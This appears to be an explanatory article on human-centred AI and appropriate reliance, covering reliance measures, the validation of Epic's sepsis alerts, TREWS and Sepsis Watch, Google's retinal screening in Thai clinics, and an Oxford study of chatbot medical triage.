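# Human-centred AI in healthcare, driving and customer service: case studies in interaction design and appropriate reliance

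## Reliance, trust and what makes reliance appropriate

Human-centred AI is an approach to building AI systems that starts from what their users are trying to do, what they know, and what they are likely to notice or miss. It grew out of human-centred design, the older practice of studying users first, designing around their abilities and limits, and testing each version with them. Interaction design is the part of that work that deals with exchanges between the user and the machine, including what the screen shows and when, how a warning sounds, what the user can do in reply, and what happens if the user does nothing. When a machine gives advice or takes over part of a job, these choices affect whether people accept its mistakes or reject its good answers.

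Clinicians, drivers and customers differ in how much they know, how long they have to decide and how easily they can check an AI system. A clinician who gets a risk score from clinical decision support (software that gives alerts, scores or advice about a particular patient) has years of training and often minutes or hours to decide, and can check the score independently by examining the patient or ordering a blood test. The driver of a partly automated car, which steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road throughout, needs only an ordinary licence. If the car drifts towards a barrier, the driver may have a second or two to react, and can notice the error only if already watching the road. A customer who asks an airline's chatbot about a refund has plenty of time but knows far less about the airline's rules than the airline does. The customer could search the airline's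 website or try to reach an employee, but a confident answer gives little reason to do either.

### Trust and reliance

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it, while trust is an attitude. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that researchers on AI advice still cite for its definitions, described trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Drawing on social psychology, they argued that beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or the benefit does not justify the effort. As an example of reliance without trust, Schemmer, Kühl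 and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe a client who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best choice.

The link between trust in an AI and reliance on it is fairly loose. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers to a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendations, and accounted for about 18% of the variation in it. A survey showing that users trust a product is therefore weak evidence of how they use it, and even weaker evidence of whether they use it well.

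Lee and See called trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, overtrust when it exceeds that capability, and distrust when it falls short. They also asked how finely trust follows changes in capability (resolution) and whether it attaches to particular functions and moments or to the machine as a whole (specificity). These finer properties matter for design because a driver can judge a car's steering fairly in general and still badly misjudge it in heavy rain on a road with worn lane markings.

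In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is overreliance, or following a system when it is wrong. Disuse is underreliance, or neglecting a system that could help, which they said is commonly caused by false alarms. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. Parasuraman and Riley used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on the people who must work with it. Abuse can lead to misuse and disuse, so an operator's error may result from an earlier decision by a designer or manager.

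Misuse of automation can take the form of automation bias, which is accepting a machine's advice in place of one's own check of the evidence, or automation complacency, which is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. A doctor who sees the program's verdict of "no fracture" and only glances at the X-ray shows automation bias. A driver who stops watching the road after a hundred uneventful miles is complacent rather than biased, because there was no advice to accept. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish the two by how the machine first fails after a run of correct performance. Wrong advice triggers automation bias, and missing advice exposes complacency. In the studies reviewed in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one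 for the operator's attention. A remedy for automation bias, such as making advice easier to check, may do nothing for complacency, because a complacent driver isn't watching.

### Two measures of reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues object to measuring it by counting how often people end up agreeing with correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, because the count doesn't separate people who were persuaded by the advice from those who would have given the same answer without it. If a doctor already thinks a bone is broken and a program agrees, the doctor's final answer counts as appropriate reliance even though the program didn't change it.

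Each participant answers twice, once before seeing the AI's advice and once after. The measures exclude cases in which the advice only confirms the first answer. Relative AI reliance is how often participants who were wrong at first switched to the correct answer after receiving correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often participants who were right at first kept their answer after receiving wrong advice. Both are proportions from 0 to 1.

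In an invented example, a doctor and a program each judge whether the same 100 X-rays show a broken bone. The doctor then sees the program's answers and may revise the initial judgements.

| Who is right at first | X-rays | What the doctor does after seeing the advice | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | Keeps the answer | 60 |
| Only the program | 20 | Adopts 14 of the 20 corrections | 14 |
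| Only the doctor | 10 | Resists 4 of the 10 wrong suggestions | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 14/20, or 0.70, and relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. The doctor alone gets 70 X-rays right, the program alone gets 80, and the doctor with the program gets 78. The advice helped the doctor, but the patients would have done slightly better if the program had decided alone.

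Joint accuracy in this example equals 60, plus 20 times relative AI reliance, plus 10 times relative self-reliance. A doctor who always followed the program would score 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance and get 80 X-rays right, while one who always ignored it would score 0 and 1 and get 70 right. A doctor who accepted 14 of the program's good corrections would have to reject at least seven of its ten bad suggestions to get more right than the program alone. The maximum joint accuracy is 90, because neither the doctor nor the program has the right answer on ten of the X-rays.

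The simpler count gives quite different numbers for the same doctor. The program is right on 80 X-rays, and the doctor ends up agreeing on 74 of them (92.5%). It is wrong on 20, and the doctor ends up disagreeing on 4 of them (20%). The 60 easy agreements raise the first figure, and the ten shared mistakes lower the second.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the program's verdict, and the other half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was about 30% without the highlighting and 39% with it (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance stayed near 70% in both groups. People using the program did not outperform both people alone and the program alone in either group, which is the condition Schemmer and colleagues set for appropriate reliance.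 The gain from highlighting is also uncertain, because the p-value is borderline and the researchers chose the reviews so that the program was right on exactly half of them, without telling participants how accurate it was. Since the program was no more accurate than chance, participants who ignored most of its corrections weren't clearly making a mistake.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are worth measuring separately because a design can raise one while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included example cases raised relative AI reliance by somewhere between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case. They also lowered relative self-reliance by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. The comparison groups differ and the ranges are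 wide, but the pattern is what one would expect if examples make advice more persuasive whether or not it is correct.

An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the higher score is not evidence of better judgement.

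Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 peer-reviewed studies since 2018 that measured it from behaviour. Ten took the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, ten used the simpler count and two used a third scheme. Twenty tested lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Twenty studies asked participants to answer before they saw the advice. The newer measures require this, but ordinary work often does not allow it. A clinician may see an alert before forming a view, and a driver who supervises a car never gives a first answer.

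### Bad luck and bad judgement

All these scores depend on how each case turned out. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this makes them a poor test of the person. Fok and Weld ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the outcome was unlucky. Their other example is a pair of loan applications with identical details. A program predicts for both that the borrower is unlikely to default, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, a loan officer who accepted both predictions relied appropriately once and overrelied once, although nothing distinguished the two applications at the time.

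On one view, reliance should be judged by the person's strategy. It is appropriate if the person accepts the AI's advice when the AI is expected to do better than they would, and rejects it otherwise. A person who is right 60% of the time, and is unsure about the current case, should follow a program that is right 99.999% of the time. Following it is still appropriate in the rare case where the program is wrong.

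If the expectation rests only on each party's average record, the person does best by always following the better party, so the pair can never outperform that party. To do better, the person needs to know something about the particular case, as an experienced photographer knows that a camera's automatic exposure is unreliable in snow.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned this idea into a measurement. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree:

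γ = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own)

They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own first answer and the AI's recommendation, and who makes the best choice between the two answers that this information allows. The ideal decision-maker's expected score is the benchmark, and their level of reliance is the appropriate one. The baseline is the score from always following either the person or the AI, whichever is better on average.

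In the X-ray example, the doctor and the program disagree on 30 images. Suppose 15 of these show a metal implant, and the implant is the only clue to which of them is right. On the 15 images without an implant, the program is right 14 times and the doctor once. On the 15 with an implant, the program is right 6 times and the doctor 9. The ideal decision-maker follows the program on the images without an implant and the doctor on the others, and gets 14 + 9 = 23 of the disputed images right. Adding the 60 images on which both were right gives a benchmark of 83, against a baseline of 80.

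This ideal decision-maker looks flawed when scored by outcomes. Its relative AI reliance is 14/20, or 0.70, the same as the real doctor's, and its relative self-reliance is 0.90. The six missed corrections count as underreliance, although the decision-maker could not have chosen better with the information available.

The real doctor followed the program on 20 of the 30 disputed images (14 good corrections and 6 bad ones), whereas the ideal decision-maker would have followed it on 15. Guo and colleagues ask how well the ideal decision-maker would do if it also had to follow the program on 20. The best plan would be to follow it on all 15 plain images and any five with implants, for an expected score of 82. This is one X-ray below the benchmark, and Guo and colleagues call the difference reliance loss because it comes from following the program too often. The remaining gap of four X-rays,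 from 82 down to the doctor's actual 78, is discrimination loss, which comes from following the program on the wrong images. (They report both losses as fractions of the distance between baseline and benchmark, here three X-rays.) Pointing out how implants affect the program's accuracy would address this larger loss, whereas telling the doctor to be more sceptical in general would address the smaller one.

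The split also explains why the doctor seems to have relied on the program both too little, judging by a score of 78 against its 80, and too much, judging by the six accepted errors. Guo and colleagues found the same apparent contradiction in published experiments. In one by Bansal and colleagues, which they reanalysed, people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people recognise where an AI is likely to fail, rather than aim to adjust their overall trust in it. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers. An experiment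 like this can hardly show whether a design helps people add anything of their own.

The method's weak point is its benchmark. Real cases do not fall into two groups with known success rates, and if every case is unique, nobody can observe how often the AI is right on cases like it. For their reanalyses, Guo and colleagues used an upper bound that treats the outcomes in the data, including those due to luck, as if an ideal observer could have foreseen them. This can exaggerate discrimination loss. They repeated the calculation after grouping similar cases and report that their conclusions held.

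### What each kind of evidence can establish

Few records from hospitals, driving or call centres include a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer for every case. Most evidence about reliance in actual use comes in other forms, each covering a different part of the problem.

After a serious crash, investigators from a body such as the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstruct events from recorders, wreckage and interviews. They can often establish when the car gave a warning, what the display showed and how long the driver had gone without touching the wheel. There is hardly better evidence that a failure can happen and of the steps that lead to it. But it is almost no help in estimating how often the failure happens, because investigators start from crashes and nobody writes a report about the drives on which someone caught the same error in time.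 Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a missed warning look more obvious than it was to the driver.

In a validation study, researchers test the software alone by running it on cases whose true outcome they know and counting its hits and misses. Ideally, the patients come from hospitals that did not supply the data used to build it. For the invented X-ray program, such a study would produce the figure of 80 out of 100, but it could not produce the 78, which depends on what the doctor does with the advice.

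The most reliable way to measure the effect of introducing the tool is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign patients, clinicians or whole wards to work with the tool or without it. The groups should then be alike on average, so a difference too large for chance to explain is an effect of introducing the tool. A big enough trial could detect the doctor's improvement from 70 to 78, but researchers would not know that the doctor had accepted six wrong suggestions unless they had also collected the doctor's first answers. The trial also measures the combined effect of the software, screen layout and training in the version that staff used at the time, and a later update may behave differently.

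A tribunal has the narrower job of settling a dispute between two parties. When a customer loses money over a chatbot's false answer, the adjudicator uses the two sides' evidence to decide what the chatbot told the customer, what the customer did next and who must bear the loss. The ruling may depend on whether the customer's reliance was reasonable, given what the customer could have known at the time. That question is much closer to Fok and Weld's test of strategy than to a count of outcomes. A decision in a small claim usually does not bind other courts, though other companies may read it as a warning. It also does not show how many other customers received the same false answer and never complained.

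## Sepsis alerts and the cost of interrupting clinicians

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Clinicians treat it with antibiotics and fluids. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Early sepsis is hard to tell apart from other illnesses, so many hospitals use software that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the electronic record, and alerts staff when the risk is high.

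An interruptive alert appears over the clinician's work and stays there until the clinician responds. A non-interruptive alert waits in a list or side panel. For either kind, the hospital has to choose a threshold, the score at which the alert appears. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alert catches, and positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. Lowering the threshold catches more patients with sepsis but usually reduces the positive predictive value, because the additional patients flagged have lower scores and are less likely to have sepsis.

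### The Michigan test of Epic's alert

Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre in 2018 and 2019. They used a threshold of 6.

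| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alert caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Those 843 were 12% of the 6,971 alerted hospitalisations, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The score stayed below the threshold in 83% of hospitalisations without sepsis, but these outnumbered the hospitalisations with sepsis by 14 to 1, so the other 17% produced about seven false alarms for every correct alert.

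Many of the correct alerts would have added little, because only 183 of the 843 patients with correct alerts had not received timely antibiotics. Those 183 were one in every 38 patients with an alert.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quoted in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid-response team trying to catch as many cases as possible, and that a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses. It said each health system needs to balance missed cases against false alarms for each type of user. It added that the model, used in real time, would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

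A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, as Epic says, but it would also have missed all of the 1,709 patients whom the lower one missed, and probably more. In reply to another study, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that a threshold several points higher than most of its customers use would make alerts less timely. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and by how much depends on how well the scores separate patients with sepsis from those without it. Researchers measure this separation with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

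The argument about the 183 patients is stronger. Suppose checking an alerted patient takes five minutes. At 38 checks for each patient whose antibiotics were late, staff would spend a little over three hours finding each such patient. Many hospitals would consider that worthwhile for a disease this dangerous. But the calculation leaves out the harm from unnecessary antibiotics, and it assumes that staff check the thirty-eighth alert as carefully as the first.

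### Fatigue and reasonable dismissal

Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians respond less to alerts because most of them have proved unhelpful. It does harm when a clinician ignores a correct alert that they would have acted on if earlier ones had been better. Dismissing an alert after considering it is not alert fatigue. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, an interview study with 15 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania (2022), a nurse complained about alerts triggered by every small change in heart rate. A patient's heart rate might be 120 because they had just got out of bed for the first time in two weeks, and a nurse who knows that has good reason to dismiss the alert.

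Another clinician in the study described dismissing sepsis alerts when confident in the treatment plan for a patient they had followed for days. The same clinician admitted to pressing the button "just to get it off the screen because I'm trying to do something else". The first kind of dismissal is a judgement and the second is closer to fatigue, but a hospital that counts only clicks can't distinguish between them.

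A low response rate is therefore hard to interpret. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Suppose that 12 of every 100 alerts there were correct, as at Michigan, and that staff responded to 13. They judged almost perfectly if those 13 included all 12 correct alerts, but would have caught only one or two of the 12 if they picked at random. To distinguish these cases, the hospital would need to record responses to correct and false alerts separately, as measures of appropriate reliance do for good and bad advice. It would also need to track those responses over time, since fatigue should reduce the response to correct alerts.

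The Michigan researchers inferred heavy alert fatigue from the number of alerts, without observing anyone respond to them. Their inference is plausible, but the low positive predictive value would be a problem even if nobody tired of the alerts. Reminding staff to take every alert seriously might counter fatigue, but with so many false alerts it would mostly lead to more unnecessary checks and treatment.

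### Alerts that come after the clinician has acted

Some alerts are correct but useless because the clinician already suspects sepsis. Suppose a doctor suspects it at 10:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The original Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so the patient's score rises at 10:15. At 11:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who compares the score with the time of the formal diagnosis will count this as a correct prediction made 45 minutes in advance, even though the doctor suspected sepsis first.

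Researchers call this label leakage. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis, and tested the model while excluding more and more of its later scores.

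| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment appeared before patients met the formal criteria in 85% of hospitalisations with sepsis, so the restriction in the last row affects most cases. Under that restriction, the model did no better than chance.

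A less damaging explanation for part of the decline is that records contain less information early in a hospital stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using clinicians' orders. When they excluded predictions made after the first sign of treatment, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Missing information seems to account for much of the decline, and the larger fall in Epic's model suggests that it also depended on clinicians' orders.

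The way Epic developed the model helps explain why the company reported better results. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. A model built on those data learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, and Epic's tests leave out patients whose sepsis clinicians miss.

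### Epic's second model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible statistical method, is trained to predict sepsis as clinically defined, and lets each hospital system train it on local patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. When the researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of alerted patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model at the same sensitivity. When they counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new model's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

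The sensitivity of 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour if no count is available. These patients made up 30% of the cases at Michigan, so the alert would have caught about 42% of all cases there. Patients also counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could therefore appear correct because it had prompted those orders, and untreated sepsis would not count as a missed case. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals introduced the new model, so prompted orders are less likely to have had a large effect on the results.

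Even the improved model would interrupt staff often. If they responded to every score above the threshold, they would assess 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Suppressing further alerts about the same patient for eight hours substantially reduces interruptions, but the remaining alerts are no more likely to be right.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem of alerts influencing the diagnosis by running the new model silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, where clinicians could not see its scores. At a threshold of 9, it caught 82% of cases and correctly identified one patient for every 8.7 it flagged. That is close to the workload of eight patients per case in the 2021 Michigan study, but that alert caught only 33% of cases. Sepsis was also less common in the Massachusetts data, at 2.9% of encounters against 6.6% of hospitalisations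 at Michigan, and its frequency directly affects the positive predictive value:

PPV = (sensitivity × sepsis rate) / [sensitivity × sepsis rate + false-positive rate × (1 − sepsis rate)]

The Massachusetts figures, which include a false-positive rate of 19.3%, give a positive predictive value of about 11%. If sepsis had been as common as in the Michigan study and the model had worked equally well, that value would have been about 23%. But accuracy can also vary between hospitals. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the old model at nine hospitals, which found that it performed worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more illnesses. The definition of sepsis also matters. Under the one that US hospitals use for quality reporting, the new model's positive predictive value in Massachusetts was only 6.8%.

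*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), from the New York health system Northwell Health, gathered independent tests of several Epic tools. It found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, with results at individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic told TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that most of the studies covered its first-generation models, as did all of the sepsis studies. The review is therefore a poor guide to the new sepsis model, but in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original, while 95 used the new version.

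### TREWS and Sepsis Watch

At five Johns Hopkins hospitals, clinicians who receive an alert from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) open a page in the patient's record and enter whether they think the patient has sepsis. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters over two years, about one for every 15 encounters. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, most of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. The system's sensitivity was 82%.

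Staff helped design the TREWS screen, and in response to clinicians' feedback the developers also made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone. Waiting reduces the warning time but should prevent alerts about patients who have only a fever or a fast pulse. The hospitals also spent two years building the system into the work of about 2,000 doctors, nurses and other staff, Scientific American reported.

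The 38% at Johns Hopkins and the 12% at Michigan measure different things. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians judged whether the patient had sepsis after seeing the alert, and some may have agreed with it too readily. The Michigan researchers applied fixed criteria to the records afterwards.

Duke University Hospital chose a different arrangement for Sepsis Watch. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes how clinicians, administrators and data scientists designed the working routine while the model was still in development. The model estimates every hour whether a patient in the emergency department will develop sepsis in the next four hours, and a web page displays the results. A nurse from the hospital's rapid-response team watches the page and telephones the emergency doctor about patients who may need treatment. The nurse handles the uncertain cases first and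 looks at the patient's record before calling the doctor.

The workload seems manageable. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that during a six-month pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and seven were at high risk. The review also says the system improved compliance with treatment standards, but the figures it gives, such as 62% of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours, come from before the launch. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.96 at four emergency departments in another health system. This result supports the accuracy of the model's predictions, but does not show whether the nurse's calls help patients.

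### Whether the interface deserves the credit

The evidence on patient outcomes is stronger for TREWS. Roy Adams and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics, Physician's Weekly reported. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. This relative reduction of 18.7% implies mortality of roughly 14.3% rather than 17.6%. The reduction was 4.5 points among patients whom the system also flagged as high risk (Medical Xpress, 2022). Adams and colleagues suggest that future systems could issue fewer alerts by prioritising such patients. Several of the researchers disclosed financial ties to Bayesian Health, a health-AI company.

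Every patient in this analysis had an alert on the same kind of screen, so the study compares quick confirmation with slow or absent confirmation and has no group treated without TREWS. Quick confirmation may be a sign of something else that helps patients. A ward with enough staff can answer alerts and do everything else promptly, while a late response may come from an overstretched team, as Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out. Clinicians may also confirm typical cases faster than puzzling ones. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but it is difficult to tell from hospital records how busy a team was at a particular hour.

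Comparing TREWS with Epic's original model cannot settle the matter either, because the two differed in their training data, their definitions of what to predict and the support they had from the hospitals that used them. The commentary on the 13% response rate acknowledges these differences but still cites clinicians' involvement in the design as a major reason for TREWS's better results. That may be true, but part of the clinicians' influence came through the rule about organ dysfunction, which changed which patients set off an alert. Because the same consultation shaped both the interface and the model, it is difficult even in principle to separate their contributions.

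Other hospitals have compared results before and after introducing an alert. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points and compliance with recommended treatment rose by 5.0 points after two emergency departments introduced a model called COMPOSER. Nurses reported passing on their concern to the doctor or other responsible clinician in about 55% of cases, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. Passing on the concern may well have sped up treatment, but nurses are also more likely to do so for patients who look seriously ill, who tend to get antibiotics sooner anyway.

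At a children's health system, a sepsis score above the threshold triggered an interruptive message to the nurse, and clinicians then called a "sepsis huddle", a brief team meeting about the patient. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared 741 cases of sepsis before this change with 1,114 afterwards, at two emergency departments. The average time to the first dose of fluids fell by 16.7 minutes (p = 0.03), and the time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a borderline result (p = 0.05). Deaths within 30 days went from 45 of the 741 children (6.1%) to 52 of the 1,114 (4.7%), a difference that chance could explain. The model was less accurate than its vendor had reported, so the huddle may have helped by letting staff discard false alarms quickly. But the alert and the huddle were introduced together, which makes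 their effects hard to separate, and other aspects of care could also have improved during the study, which covered more than three years.

A randomised trial makes it less likely that changes over time will be mistaken for an effect of the alert. Only three of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, measured the effects of an alert on care or patients, and one of them was a randomised trial in Thailand. About 68% of patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% in the usual-care group. The trial is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but it doesn't show how much the interface contributed. To find out, a hospital would have to randomly assign wards to either a pop-up or a nurse's call, and keep the model, threshold and staffing the same in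 both groups.

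## Medical tools that tested well and met trouble in use

A medical tool that does well in a validation study may still do little to help its users or their patients. It may be unable to read the images that a busy clinic produces, or a user may misunderstand a correct answer. Even a better decision may change little if most patients would have recovered anyway. Unlike Epic's original sepsis alert, which was inaccurate even on hospital records, the tools in this section did well on at least part of their task in tests, and most of their difficulties appeared later.

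### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, which can lead to blindness if nobody treats it in time. In Thailand, nurses photograph patients' retinas at local clinics and send the images to an ophthalmologist, whose answer can take weeks. Google built a deep learning system, software that had learned from photographs graded by doctors, to give a result in minutes. In tests on stored photographs it performed about as well as specialists, with a sensitivity and specificity above 90%. (Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom a test correctly clears.)

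Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system in 2018 and 2019. The nurses had reason to want it, because they varied in how well they could read the photographs, and most felt able to spot the disease but not to judge its severity.

A good retinal photograph requires a dark room, so that the patient's pupils widen, and only two of the eleven clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. Poor lighting had always affected the photographs, but an ophthalmologist could often still read a dim or blurred image. Google's system did not grade any image below a set quality, which reduces the risk of a wrong reading. In the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images, including some that nurses believed they could read themselves.

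The system also needed an internet connection to send each photograph to a remote server. On slow connections, an upload took 60 to 90 seconds, and the queue of patients grew. At one clinic, the connection failed for two hours, and the nurses screened about 100 people that day instead of 200.

Much of the burden of rejected images fell on patients. Under the study's rules, nurses had to refer anyone with an ungradable photograph to a specialist, often at a distant hospital, so a patient with healthy eyes could lose a day's pay and have to make a long journey. Nurses responded by retaking photographs, sometimes repeatedly. Some discouraged patients from joining the study because they feared it would cause needless hardship.

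Rejecting photographs can lower the share of cases a system finds. Suppose 100 patients have the disease, and the system rejects 21 of their photographs and detects 90% of the cases in the rest. It finds 71 of the 100, but its sensitivity would still be 90% in a test on good-quality images. Whether the 21 patients with rejected photographs are diagnosed depends on whether they go to the hospital.

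Google later changed the procedure. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes workshops with nurses, camera operators and retinal specialists. After these, specialists would review ungradable images alongside the patient's medical record instead of automatically referring every such patient, which saves some patients a journey without requiring better software.

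The system remained accurate in a larger Thai study, published in 2022 and led by Paisan Ruamviboonsuk, one of Beede's co-authors. Among 7,651 patients at nine clinics, it detected sight-threatening disease with a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 95%, while the specialists who reviewed the images had a sensitivity of 85% and a similar specificity. In 2024 Google announced that it was licensing the model to partners in Thailand and India. The slow uploads and rejected photographs were therefore problems of an early deployment, but they were serious even though the system could read most of the images it accepted.

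### Chatbots and the public

Nurses in Thailand at least knew what kind of image the system needed, but a member of the public who asks a chatbot about a symptom has to decide which details to mention and then work out what the reply means for them. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests chatbots' advice to patients, cites a survey in which 41% of those who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. Deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and from whom, is called triage.

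Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied how well chatbots help with this decision in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Large language models (LLMs) are the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The university's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls it the largest user study of LLMs for medical decisions by the general public.

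Doctors helped to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in Britain and randomly assigned them either to use one of three models or to rely on whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R. Participants then said what condition might explain the symptoms and what they would do next. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no participant in between. Reuters reported these results, in Newsmax's *Study* (2026):

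| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, written by researchers including a GP, reports that people with a chatbot were no better at choosing what to do than people without one, and were less likely to identify the condition.

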